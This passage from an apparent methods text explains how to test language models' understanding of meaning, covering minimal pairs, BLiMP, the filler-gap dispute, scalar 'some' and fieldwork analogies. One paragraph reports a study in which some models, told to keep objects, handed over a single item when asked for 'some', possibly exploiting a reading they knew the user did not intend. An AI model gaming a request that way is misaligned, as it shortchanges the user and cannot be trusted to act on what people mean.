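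A test may use confidential material, such as a company's internal messages or a patient's words. Both *GUIDE-LLM* and Baltes and colleagues allow redacted or representative examples of such material, and Baltes and colleagues also require authors to mark altered passages. This protects privacy, but readers can't repeat a test of wording if they have only a summary of the wording.

The same is true of hazardous items, such as those testing whether a model recognises a veiled request for instructions to make a poison. In both cases, it is better for the tester to deposit the full record with an archive that releases it only to people with a good reason to see it. The tester also publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a checksum that is practically impossible to forge, so that anyone who later gains access can confirm that nobody rewrote the items after the results came in. Most readers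 still have to trust the few people with access, because they can't check the record themselves.

Publishing harmless items is risky too, because Dana's story and its expected answer may enter a future model's training text once they are on the web. The International Network advises evaluators to keep questions or answers private, and warns that training on a test's format, not just its contents, can raise scores. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes an official version of this approach, in which developers voluntarily submit models for testing on unseen data. But if a story is private, readers can't judge whether it is natural or whether "not all" is the ordinary inference from it.

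Testers can avoid some of this by publishing a generator, a program that builds new stories from a template. With 12 settings, 10 speakers and 5 totals, it could produce 600 versions of Dana's story, including some about broken cups or late trains instead of deleted files. The tester publishes the program with a few sample stories and deposits the exact test items privately. A second tester can then generate stories that no model has read, though the results will differ somewhat because the stories do. The sample is closer to 12 stories than to 600, because changing Dana to Omar adds almost nothing. A model that has learned the template may also recognise all 600.

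The last worry is that authors will fill in the forms and change nothing else. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge this, and kept their list short partly for that reason. They reply that a reminder can prevent omissions, since in their experience of supervising students and reviewing manuscripts, authors often leave out even the model version or the prompts. In *How to use GUIDE-LLM* they recommend completing the checklist during a study instead of at the end, when some details are hard to recover.

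A completed form can still contain a poor answer. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which used language models to write explanations for an experiment, the entry for one model reads "chatgpt-4o-latest, March 27, 2025 snapshot", with access from March to June 2025. The name is an alias, so the model used in June may not have been the one used in March. The form at least lets a reader notice this problem from the entry alone.

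Checklists help less when the test itself is badly designed. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that researchers can tune prompts and settings until they get the result they want, and suggest that preregistration, which means filing a public plan before the data come in, may also be needed. A plan would stop a tester from choosing the best of five wordings afterwards, but not from planning a poor comparison, such as one in which the half-check story is also longer, names a different speaker and uses a different verb. Even with a complete record of that test, nobody would know which of these differences had changed the answer.

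## Minimal pairs: what they hold constant and what they isolate

Ideally, the two items of a minimal pair differ in only one respect, so any difference in the responses must be caused by it. Most real pairs also differ in other ways, and much of the work is finding those differences.

### Changing the expression or changing the context

A minimal pair can change the wording in a fixed context (an expression pair) or change the context for the same wording (a context pair). Matthewson gives an example of each from Gitksan.

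Gitksan has a plain future, *dim*, and a progressive future, *yukw dim*. Researchers suspected that only one of them could be used to make an offer, much as "I'll bring bread" is an offer in English and "I'm going to bring bread" sounds more like an announcement. They described a potluck dinner where the host hopes somebody will bring fry bread, nobody has promised to, and a guest who has made no plans decides to offer. The consultant accepted the guest's reply with the plain future and rejected it with the progressive, commenting that "it's just saying that you're going to bring the fried bread". Judging by this comment, the rejected sentence would be acceptable for announcing a plan, so the pair depends on its context as much as on its wording.

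Matthewson counts the two sentences as a minimal pair even though the marker for "I" is attached to the verb in one and to the future word in the other. This is because *yukw* brings a different clause type with it, and the change of marker follows automatically. Whether two sentences differ in only one way therefore depends on an analysis of the language, and a tester who only counts changed words can get it wrong.

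A minimal pair can be informative even when the responses are the same. The context pair uses the sentence "Florence went riding yesterday" with *gat*, which marks information that the speaker got from someone else. It tests whether the event has to come before the report. In one context, Florence said yesterday that she would go riding later that day. In the other, she said that she had already been. The sentence is acceptable in both, which is evidence that *gat* does not restrict the order of the event and the report.

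The two contexts also differ in whether the speaker volunteers the information or answers a friend's question. This didn't matter, because consultants accepted the sentence in both contexts. If they had rejected it in one, either difference could have been the reason.

### Pairs with a right answer

In research on language models, "minimal pair" usually means two sentences of which one is grammatical and the other is not, like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The best-known collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets with 67,000 pairs in all, according to Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*. A model gets a pair right if

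log P(grammatical sentence) > log P(ungrammatical sentence)

and its score is the percentage of pairs it gets right. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The rule ignores the size of the difference, so a model that barely prefers every correct sentence scores as well as one that prefers them overwhelmingly.

In the Gitksan research, the researchers learned about the language from the consultant's judgement. BLiMP's testers already know which sentence is correct, and they learn about the model instead. BLiMP also presents its sentences without context. That works for "Every child have studied", which is wrong in any context, but not for the progressive future, which is wrong only when the speaker wants to make an offer. In most tests of meaning, including the files test, neither item contains a mistake.

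### Why the two sentences must share a meaning

Linguists have long distinguished probability from grammaticality. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was extremely improbable when he made it up, yet English speakers recognise it as grammatical. So it isn't obvious why comparing probabilities should reveal anything about a model's grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, derive an answer from a simple account of how people produce text.

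On this account, a writer starts with a message *m* and either expresses it grammatically (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical expression. (To allow this, they treat "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as different messages.) They also assume that errors are rare, with a small probability ε that varies little between messages, and that a string with an error usually stays close to the correct one. Finally, no vastly more probable message may lie within an error or two of the sentences in the test. It follows that, approximately,

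log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c

where *c* is roughly constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves the cost of the error.

If the two sentences express different messages, the probabilities of those messages don't cancel. Suppose one sentence in a hundred contains an error and there are ten equally likely errors to make. Any particular error then makes a string about a thousand times less probable than the correct version. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical, but people write about an unnamed "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. If the message about "he" is more than a thousand times as probable as the one about Cordelia, a model that has learned both the grammar and the facts will give the higher probability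 to the ungrammatical sentence. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because English texts usually mention only one moon.

Even published pairs can be badly matched. A collection of examples from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* pairs a grammatical sentence about bruised apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". No plausible slip would turn one into the other, so we learn little about grammar by comparing their probabilities.

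Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from their account and tested them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, with two models for each language. They expected the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair to rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message, and the correlation to weaken as the sentences differed more in meaning. The results largely matched these expectations. But the two sentences in a pair also share most of their words, which would produce much of the correlation under almost any theory. The researchers estimated similarity of meaning with a separate language model, and sentences it rates as close in meaning will often share more words too.

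They also expected a larger gap in log probability to go with a larger gap in human acceptability ratings, and this held in both languages. In English, the match was again weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese. The Chinese collection had only 213 pairs, with a narrower range of differences in meaning, so it may have been too limited to show the effect.

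The last prediction was that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the researchers pooled all the sentences. The AUROC never exceeded 0.75 with any of the five scoring formulas they used, although the same models got about 80 per cent of the pairs right. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the log probabilities of messages vary with a standard deviation of 15, and an error lowers a sentence's log probability by 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If both are normally distributed, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence will be more probable than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one only about 63 per cent of the time. Within a pair, both sentences have the same message, so only the effect of the error varies, and the grammatical sentence is more probable about 92 per cent of the time.

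Evelina Leivada and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from poor separation. They argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison differs from people in an important way. If probability reflected grammar, some threshold should divide grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that a test has to suit the system, and that language models learn to predict text, not to sort sentences. Their positive evidence is the 80 per cent, since a model that had learned little grammar would also separate the sentences poorly. They admit that their account doesn't explain why models that almost always write grammatical text give so many ungrammatical sentences a higher probability than grammatical ones.

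In a test of meaning, sentences such as "Some of the files were deleted" and "Only some of the files were deleted" differ in meaning by design, so the analysis implies that comparing their probabilities mostly shows which message is more common. The files test avoids this problem by comparing the probability of the *same answer* after each version of the story.

### How a pair fails

The files test, as described so far, is not quite a minimal pair. In one version "Dana checked all twenty", and in the other she "checked only ten of the twenty". The second version is three words longer. It also contains "only", which might suggest "not all" by itself. The first contains "all", which the question repeats. A model that responded to these words and ignored what Dana knew could give different answers to the two versions.

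A better pair changes the size of the folder instead. "A folder held twenty files. Dana checked twenty files" describes a full check, and replacing the first "twenty" with "forty" makes it a half check. The two stories differ by one word and are equally long. The folder is larger in the half-check version, so some items should use ten and twenty files in place of twenty and forty, to show whether size matters by itself.

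Even a one-word change can alter how software divides the text into tokens, and the earlier comparison of Ukrainian names showed how much an extra token can affect a score. Katz points to a related problem, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues described in 2021. An answer's probability is spread over its possible spellings, such as "Paris" with and without a space before it, or in capitals. The answer with the highest total probability can therefore score lower than one with fewer spellings. Katz recommends keeping the formatting consistent, giving answer tokens the same leading space as in ordinary text, and repeating the test with several response formats.

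Word frequency and plausibility cause trouble for the same reason that Cordelia does. If one story has deleted files and its partner has deleted mountains, the model may be responding to the implausibility of deleting mountains. A change can also alter the apparent purpose of the question. People rarely mention that someone checked exactly half a folder unless it matters, so the half-check story looks more like a logic puzzle. A model that treats it as one may answer "no" for reasons unrelated to Dana's knowledge.

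Testers can measure some of these side effects with a pair whose difference should not affect the answer. If changing the speaker from Dana to Omar shifts the rate of "yes" by 8 points, then a 10-point shift between the full and half checks is weak evidence that the difference in meaning caused it.

Even well-matched pairs may mislead testers about how a model behaves in use. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) found that comparing a machine translation system's preferences between two ready-made texts can produce false positives, though researchers often assumed that these preferences would predict the system's general behaviour. One reason to expect this is that a pair forces a ranking even when the system would never have written either text. They recommended testing only well-motivated hypotheses and building pairs from machine-generated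 translations instead of human ones, because machine-generated translations are closer to what a system produces in use. In a files test that compares the probabilities of ready-made conclusions, the tester could follow this advice by first asking the model "What do we now know about the folder?" and taking the wording of the conclusions from its replies.

More recent work has focused on the opposite error, in which faulty pairs make a model look worse than it is. Hu and colleagues warn that loosely matched pairs can hide a model's grammatical knowledge, and the same criticism arose in a dispute about whether two sentences are enough.

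### The filler-gap dispute

In "We know what the lion devoured yesterday", linguists call "what" a filler. It stands for the thing devoured and leaves a gap after the verb, where the object would normally be. A filler and a gap each require the other, so including or omitting each gives four sentences, with an asterisk marking the ungrammatical ones.

| | With "what" | With "that" |
|---|---|---|
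| Object missing | We know what the lion devoured yesterday. | *We know that the lion devoured yesterday. |
| Object present | *We know what the lion devoured the zebra yesterday. | We know that the lion devoured the zebra yesterday. |

*Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2022) uses this design to test whether models can learn the pattern from text. The paper addresses the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children know more about their language than they could learn from the speech around them, so some of this knowledge must be innate. If a program without built-in grammar learns the pattern from a similar amount of text, the argument is weaker.

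They measured surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given the words before it. In the top row, "yesterday" should have a lower surprisal in the sentence with "what" than in the one with "that". But one row isn't enough, because "what" might make all later words easier to predict. In the bottom row, "what" should raise the surprisal of "the zebra", which appears where a reader would expect a gap. If "what" lowers surprisal in one row and raises it in the other, a general effect of the word can't explain both results. This pattern is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on another.

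The design also works for islands, the parts of a sentence where English does not allow a gap. The subject in "I know who the painting by fetched a high price" is an island, so the sentence is ungrammatical. Inside an island, changing "that" to "who" should no longer matter. Wilcox and colleagues found that models learned the basic pattern and many of the island restrictions, and took this as evidence against the innateness argument for these sentences.

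Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied with harder cases, such as the parasitic gap in "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely". The gap after "about" is in an island and would be ungrammatical alone, but the gap after "damage" makes it acceptable. Lan and colleagues tested seven models, whose training text was equivalent to between ten months and more than 36,000 years of a child's experience. They concluded that the models did not adequately approximate what speakers know. One model improved considerably when they retrained it on text with many added examples of the difficult constructions, so they tentatively attributed its earlier failure to the scarcity of such examples in ordinary text.

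Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, object to how Lan and colleagues measured success. One item was "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother soon", which is grammatical. Adding "you" after "bother" makes it ungrammatical. GPT-2 assigned "soon" a surprisal of 22.98 bits and "you" only 4.14, a difference of 18.84 bits that looks like a preference for the ungrammatical sentence. But "you" is a much more common word than "soon". In the version with "that" instead of "who" and "Jennifer" in the first gap, where "you" is correct, the difference was 17.57 bits, also in favour of "you".

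Lan and colleagues had anticipated this and used a second measure, which subtracts one difference from the other. For this item, the result is −1.27 bits. The model still errs, but most of the apparent error came from the two words. Pistotti and colleagues object to the subtraction because the version with "that" also fills the first gap, so two things change at once.

They therefore wrote new items with all eight combinations of filler, first gap and second gap, and analysed 33 of them. They changed only "who" to "that" and measured the effect at the second gap, or at the object in its place. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

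| Effect of "who" on GPT-2's surprisal, in bits | Second object missing | Second object present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gap present | −2.61 | +1.32 | 3.93 |
| First gap filled | −3.50 | +4.22 | 7.72 |

"Who" makes a missing object less surprising and a present one more surprising, whether or not there is an earlier gap. Pistotti and colleagues conclude that direct pairs are more transparent than an interaction, but their figures suggest that testers need both. The −2.61 alone could be a general effect of "who", but the +1.32 rules this out. Together, the two numbers are an interaction, and a clean one because the first gap stays the same.

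The different verdicts came mainly from the items, not the choice of measure. On the same measures, GPT-2 passed the interaction measure 87.9 per cent of the time with the new items, compared with 68.8 per cent with the old ones, and its score on the direct preference between the two endings rose from 5.6 to 51.5 per cent. *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025) identifies likely causes in the original material, including ambiguous words and ungrammatical sentences that a reader could repair in some other way.

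These results don't settle the argument about children, because GPT-2's training text amounts to about 730 years of what a child hears, and 33 items is a small sample. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgements of parasitic gaps were nearly perfect in English. This shows that a large model can learn the pattern, but not that the amount of language a child hears would be enough.

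### Four versions of the files story

The files test needs a second contrast for the same reason the lion sentences do. A partial check may lower the rate of "yes" answers because Dana's "some" no longer implies "not all", or because a careless check makes everything she says less believable. Replacing "some" with "only some" helps separate these explanations. "Only some" excludes "all" by its meaning, so what Dana knew should matter much less, while doubts about her reliability should affect both sentences similarly.

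The table gives invented rates at which a model answers that not all of the files were deleted.

| Dana's sentence | Full check | Half check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some of the files were deleted" | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| "Only some of the files were deleted" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The interaction is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. The columns give the same figure, since adding "only" raises the rate by 0.45 after a half check and by 0.15 after a full one. A tester who ran only the first row would attribute the whole 0.35 to how the model handles "some", although 0.05 of it also appears in the row with "only", where the effect doesn't depend on that.

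The subtraction assumes that a general effect would be equally large in both rows, which is doubtful when rates are close to 1. A rate of 0.95 has little room to rise, so differences near the top of the scale tend to be small whatever their cause. Many researchers therefore also compare log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper limit. With the rates in the table, the differences in log odds are 1.59 and 0.75, so an interaction of 0.84 remains. But if the "only some" rates had been 0.98 and 0.91, the interaction would have been 0.28 in probabilities and almost zero in log odds. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish all four rates so readers can try the other scale.

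Each story should appear in all four versions, because some stories invite a "yes" more than others whatever Dana knew. If A and B are a story's rates after the full and the half check, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between A and B across stories. Suppose both rates vary between stories with a standard deviation of 0.20, and ρ is 0.8. The variance of the difference is then 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.064 = 0.016. With twenty stories, the average difference has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the tester had used twenty stories for the full check and twenty unrelated ones for the half check, the correlation would be zero and the standard error 6.3 points. Matching the precision of the paired test would take a hundred stories for each version.

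These figures assume enough runs to measure every rate almost exactly. Pairing cancels what the two versions of a story share, but not the randomness of individual answers, which is independent for each version. With the run-to-run variance of 0.17 from the earlier example, *k* runs of each version add 2 × 0.17 / *k* to the variance of each story's difference. At twenty runs this is 0.017, slightly more than the 0.016 from the stories themselves, and the standard error rises to 4.1 points.

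For the interaction, the tester calculates (A − B) − (C − D) for every story, where C and D are the rates for "only some", and analyses the results as a single sample. If twenty stories give an average of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.056 and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.42. An interaction usually needs more stories than a simple difference. If all four rates have the same variance and every pair of rates has the same correlation, the interaction has twice the variance of a simple difference.

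## From a difference in behaviour to a claim about meaning

An interaction of 0.30 shows that a model's answers about the deleted files depend jointly on what Dana said and how much she had checked. It does not show that the model knows what "some" means, or that it means by "some" what English speakers mean. How far these claims go beyond the result depends on what "meaning" stands for.

### Four senses of "meaning"

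"Some of the files were deleted" has a meaning in English whether Dana writes it, a model generates it or a faulty printer produces it by accident. English speakers together determine this public meaning, so we can't discover it by testing one model.

Dana also means something *by* the sentence. In 1957, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that a speaker who means something intends to affect an audience, for example by giving them a belief, and intends this to happen partly because they recognise the intention. If Dana wants her colleague to conclude that a few files survive, that is part of what she means, although her sentence doesn't state it. Saying the same of a model credits it with intentions towards its reader. One reply is poor evidence for this, because the same text could be produced without any intention to inform. Many exchanges could provide better evidence, for instance if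 the model rephrased when a reader misunderstood and stopped once the reader understood. A sceptic could still answer that training can produce such behaviour without any intention.

A word also has a role in the system that uses it. Certain circumstances lead to the word, and the word leads to further thoughts, words and actions. For example, a half-empty folder leads Dana to say "some", and a colleague who hears her looks for the surviving files. Behavioural tests bear most directly on this kind of meaning, because a tester can change what comes before a word and record what comes after it. They show how the model uses the word, but give only indirect evidence of the word's role in the model's internal processing.

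Reference is the link between words and the things they pick out, such as between "the files" and the actual files on Dana's disk. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both say the same things about "water", yet Putnam argued that they are talking about different liquids. If he was right, two respondents can give identical answers to every question and still refer to different things, so behaviour alone can't show what a word refers to. This problem hardly affects the files test, because the folder exists only in the story.

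### The argument and its premises

To get from responses to a claim about how a model uses an expression E, a tester needs an argument like this one:

1. The two items differ only in E.
2. The model's behaviour differs reliably between them.
3. Sensitivity to the meaning of E explains the difference better than its rivals do.
4. So the model uses E with that meaning.

In a context pair, both items contain E and differ only in a circumstance that E's meaning makes relevant, such as how much Dana checked.

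Differences in length, frequency or plausibility can make the opening premise false. Even with a perfect one-word change, the test may not show which property of the word the model responded to, because a model learns whatever regularly accompanies a word in its training text. People may often write "only some", for example, to correct somebody who thought "all". Adding "only" brings in such associations along with the meaning, and editing the items cannot separate them.

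A reliable difference should appear across enough stories and runs, and it should also survive a change in the way the model answers. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports a study in which people and a language model rated ability after sentences with "even" and "only". "Even Sam solved it" suggests that Sam isn't very able, while "Only Sam solved it" suggests that he is. Some respondents saw a horizontal rating scale and others a vertical one, and the researchers also reversed the scale's labels. If "even" merely led respondents towards one end of the scale, reversing the labels should have reversed the result, but it didn't for people or for the model. Ratings for the two words differed by 2.2 points for people and about 3.6 for the model, so the model followed the human pattern but exaggerated it.

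### When the answer doesn't depend on the word

The claim that meaning explains the difference *better than rival explanations* is the hardest to establish. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested the inference from "some" to "not all" with 46 remarks from recorded telephone conversations, such as "Some places nail them for tax." Given that remark in context, the model had to say whether "Not all places nail them for tax" was true or false. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, drew the inference every time, as people did.

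The researchers then removed the remark and its context and asked the models about the conclusion alone. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still gave the expected answer to every item. This isn't surprising, because a statement that not all places do something is nearly always true. A perfect score on the original test therefore can't show that a model responds to "some".

The files test needs the same control. Suppose that Dana says only "I've finished looking", and the model answers that not all of the files were deleted 70 per cent of the time after a full check and 40 per cent after a half check. With "some", the invented rates were 80 and 45 per cent. The word therefore adds 10 points after a full check and 5 after a half check, and 30 points of the original 35-point difference between the checks appear without it. This could easily go unnoticed in the comparison with "only some", because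 those rates could not change much.

A change in a model's answer is better evidence than the answer alone, since the model's prior expectation is the same before and after. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues therefore added a second remark that withdrew the suggestion, such as "I think they *all* do that now", and checked whether the model's probability for "not all" fell. But this remark directly contradicts "not all", so the probability could fall because the model interprets "all" correctly, even if it never took "some" to exclude "all".

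Their items from natural conversation avoid this problem. "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speakers golf near home, and adding "Unfortunately the house is taking up time" cancels that suggestion. People drew the inference and then withdrew it on 72 per cent of these items, while the best model did so on 40 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 32 per cent. The GPT-5.4 figure may be too low. The researchers couldn't read this model's probabilities, so they estimated each one from ten sampled answers. If the model answers "true" nine times out of ten both before and after the second remark, the estimate stays the same, even though the underlying probability may have fallen.

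### What a theory of meaning predicts

A tester can strengthen the case for meaning by working out in advance what an explanation based on meaning predicts. The Rational Speech Act framework provides such predictions for Dana's "some". It describes a listener who reasons about how a speaker chooses words for a literal-minded listener.

Suppose some files are certainly gone, and two cases are equally likely beforehand: part of the folder is gone, or all of it. A literal listener who hears "some" learns nothing more, so the probability of "all" stays at 1/2. A listener who hears "all" gives it probability 1. The speaker uses only sentences she knows to be true, and chooses between them in proportion to the probability each would give the actual case in a literal listener's mind. If Dana has checked everything and everything is gone, "some" has a weight of 1/2 and "all" a weight of 1, so she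 says "some" a third of the time. If only part is gone, she always says "some". A listener who knows this can apply Bayes' rule:

P(all gone | "some") = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/4

After a half check, Dana has no grounds to say "all", even if every file she looked at was deleted. If she found at least one deleted file, she says "some" in both cases, and the probability stays at 1/2. "Some" no longer supports the inference to "not all", although the word and its literal meaning are unchanged.

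*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes how Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller tested this prediction on people in 2013. Their participants drew the inference less often when the speaker had seen only part of the situation. If a model does the same, vague associations with "some" are a less convincing explanation of its behaviour, because those associations would have to change with what the speaker knew.

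However, a model might have been trained on descriptions of this experiment, or of the many others on "some" and "all". "Good" can suggest "not excellent" just as "some" suggests "not all", but people draw some of these inferences much more readily than others, so Cho recommends testing many pairs of words. We would not expect a model that had learned only the textbook fact about "some" to reproduce the differences among the other pairs.

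If meaning is still the best explanation, the conclusion needs careful wording, because a model can use a word differently in different circumstances. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models a supply of objects, such as gold rings, and told them to keep as many as possible but to comply with the user's requests. When the user asked for "some" of the objects, handing over exactly one counted as exploiting a loophole, and certain models did this in certain scenarios. They may have recognised what the user wanted and picked a reading that let them keep more, or they may have taken "some" to mean "at least one". The files test supports a claim about how a model interprets "some" in a report of this kind, but it provides little evidence about what the model will do when a request conflicts with its instructions.

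### Testing the words a model produces

All of this concerns words that the tester gives the model. If the model itself writes "Some of the files were deleted", a reader wants to know whether that "some" can be relied on. A model, like a person, may respond well to a word but use it loosely. It might write "some" out of habit or caution, regardless of how many files were deleted. Pasternak, who likens string probabilities to production and prompting to comprehension, found that the two methods can differ in accuracy for the same model, which is another reason to test production separately.

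One design varies the situation and records when the model produces a given word. In fieldwork, Berthelin describes a scenario and asks what the consultant would say. In one scenario, a plate of *maktak* (whale skin with blubber) disappears from a kitchen table while the speaker's back is turned, and the only other creature in the room is a dog. The consultant's reply, which meant "My dog must have eaten my maktak", contained *niq*, the element under study. Berthelin concluded from this one reply that *niq* can express a confident inference, but not that it is limited to that use.

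With a model, the tester can repeat the scenario hundreds of times. The model reads a log that lists which of twenty files are gone and writes a one-line report for a colleague. Suppose that it uses "some" in 60 per cent of reports when twelve files are gone, and in 3 per cent when all twenty are. For a reader, the word then changes the odds as follows:

odds of "part gone" after reading "some" = odds before × (0.60 / 0.03)

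A reader who began with even odds should end at 20 to 1. The ratio measures how much evidence the model's "some" provides about the folder, whether or not the model intends to communicate anything.

*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compares how people and models, in six languages, choose among "a few", "some", "many" and "most" to describe different proportions of squares. Models that reason before answering ordered the words more like people do than models that don't, but all the models differed significantly from people in how they used them. A test that only asked whether "some" implies "not all" could miss such differences.

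*When Do LLMs Say "Some"?* points out that people also use "some" to be polite. A teacher who writes "Some of your answers need another look" may have found that all of them were wrong. The tester should therefore vary whether the reader caused the deletion. If the model switches from "all" to "some" when the reader is to blame, it is using "some" partly to be polite, and the reader can infer less about the files.

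In another design, the tester takes a sentence that the model wrote and asks the model, in a new conversation, whether it would be a good report if twelve of the twenty files were gone, and again if all twenty were. Berthelin used the fieldwork version to find the limits of *lla*, which means "can" or "be able to". In the scenario, a visitor finds an old friend's house empty and says a sentence that might mean "He could have moved". The consultant shook her head and, when asked what was strange, explained that the sentence would tell somebody that they could move out. Her explanation made it less likely that she had objected to the grammar or to the researcher's pronunciation.

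For a model, this is a metalinguistic judgement, with the problems that Hu and Levy described. A model may accept "some" when all the files are gone because the sentence is strictly true, yet never write it in that situation. If the original conversation is still in the context, the model may simply defend what it wrote. In a new conversation, it judges the sentence as it would anybody else's, and Song and colleagues' results give little reason to expect special insight into its own text.

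The most direct test of a word's role is to replace it in the model's text and see how the model continues. Suppose a model with file tools has written, "Some of the files were deleted, so I'll start with the backup." The tester changes "some" to "all", lets the model continue, and compares many runs of each version. If the model now restores the entire folder instead of looking for the remaining files, the word affected its later behaviour. Replacing "some" with "a number" is a control, since that should change little. Researchers could test the odd words that occur in some models' reasoning text the same way.

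If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the tester can't conclude that the word carries no meaning, because the log may still be in the context and the model may be relying on it. In that case, the log should not show how many files are gone. An edit can also produce text that the model would never have written, and the model's response to that oddity may look like a response to the meaning. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues considered a gentler version, in which a model continues a conversation and people judge whether the continuation fits what the speakers had implied, but decided against it because the judging would take too much expert time.

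### Asking the speaker to explain the difference

It would be easier to ask the model how "some" and "only some" differ, and fieldworkers do ask speakers such questions. Berthelin says the answers should be used as clues to what to test next, never to confirm or reject a hypothesis. People don't have direct access to the rules they follow when they speak, however well they know the language. Berthelin even doubts whether such answers should count as data.

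The work on *niq* shows why. At an early stage, a speaker of North Slope Iñupiaq described when she would say *Aalaak umiaqaġniqsuq!*, "Aalaak does have a boat!" She imagined wondering with someone whether Aalaak had one, going to check, seeing the boat and calling back the news. Berthelin asked directly whether the speaker must have seen something, as this scenario might suggest, and the answer was that she could also have heard it from somebody. Another consultant's remark that a sentence with *niq* "further affirms" what it says also suggested something worth testing. According to Matthewson, the eventual analysis was the more specific claim that *niq* indicates that the speaker has realised that something is true, and that this is relevant to the earlier conversation.

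The rule applies even more strongly to language models. A model has probably read a great deal about "some" and scalar implicature and can give a textbook account of both, whereas a consultant who has never studied semantics is unlikely to repeat the researcher's own theory. The model's account may be correct about English but wrong about how the model itself uses the word. Still, a model can suggest fifty differences between two sentences in a minute, and the tester can check each one with new items.

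### An assumption about competent speakers

Fieldworkers also rely on what Amy Rose Deal calls the equivalent judgments hypothesis, which may not hold for models. Under this hypothesis, if sentences in two languages have the same range of meanings, speakers of both languages will accept or reject them alike in any given context. Matthewson cites it to show why context must be controlled, but it also lets a fieldworker compare languages. English speakers accept "I'll bring fry bread" as an offer at the potluck, and a Gitksan speaker rejects the sentence with the progressive future in the same situation. If the hypothesis holds, the two sentences must differ in meaning.

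Testers who draw this inference attribute the difference to the sentences because they assume the speakers are competent. That assumption is no longer safe when a model and an English speaker disagree about the same sentence. Perhaps the word has a different role for the model, or the model misread the story or applied a stricter standard. Assuming competence would help the tester decide between these explanations only if the model were already known to be a competent speaker, which is often what the test was meant to find out.

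A pretest can reduce the problem. Before studying how models generalise from statements about all bears or some bears, *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) checked that the models could handle the two words in simple cases. It used 840 questions about images, such as whether all the cubes in a picture were blue, and 900 similar questions about short word problems. A model that fails such questions can't be credited with competence in "all" and "some", but a model that passes can tell when the sentences are true and may still not infer "not all" from "some".

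Deal warns in *Reasoning about equivalence in semantic fieldwork* (2014) against following the hypothesis blindly even for people, because languages differ in what they make it possible and practical to say. Similarly, a chat model that has learned in training to hedge may reject a blunt sentence that it would treat as true for every other purpose.

### Two tests of whether models go beyond surface patterns

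Critics have argued that language models lack this competence altogether. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, using questions any speaker should find easy. Because critics of Dentella's earlier work had objected to its grammar judgements, the new study used questions about content. In one prompt, John had deceived Mary and "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary had deceived Lucy. Seven models answered 40 such prompts three times each in a round limited to one-word answers, and again in a round that allowed answers of any length. The same prompts were also answered by 400 people.

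The models as a group were no more accurate than chance, and they often changed their answers when asked again. People were mostly right and rarely changed their answers. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models did not understand language as people do, possibly because they lacked a mechanism for combining grammar and meaning.

But the group average hides large differences between the models. GPT-4 was right 83 per cent of the time, and Llama 2 and Falcon 66 per cent, while Google's Bard scored below chance. The "insensitivity" in the title doesn't fit GPT-4. The researchers argued that even GPT-4 fell short because 51 of the 400 human participants made no mistakes. This compares GPT-4 with the best eighth of the participants, and doesn't show where it would have ranked among all 400. The models also did better when they had to answer in one word, so the response task accounts for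 part of the result.

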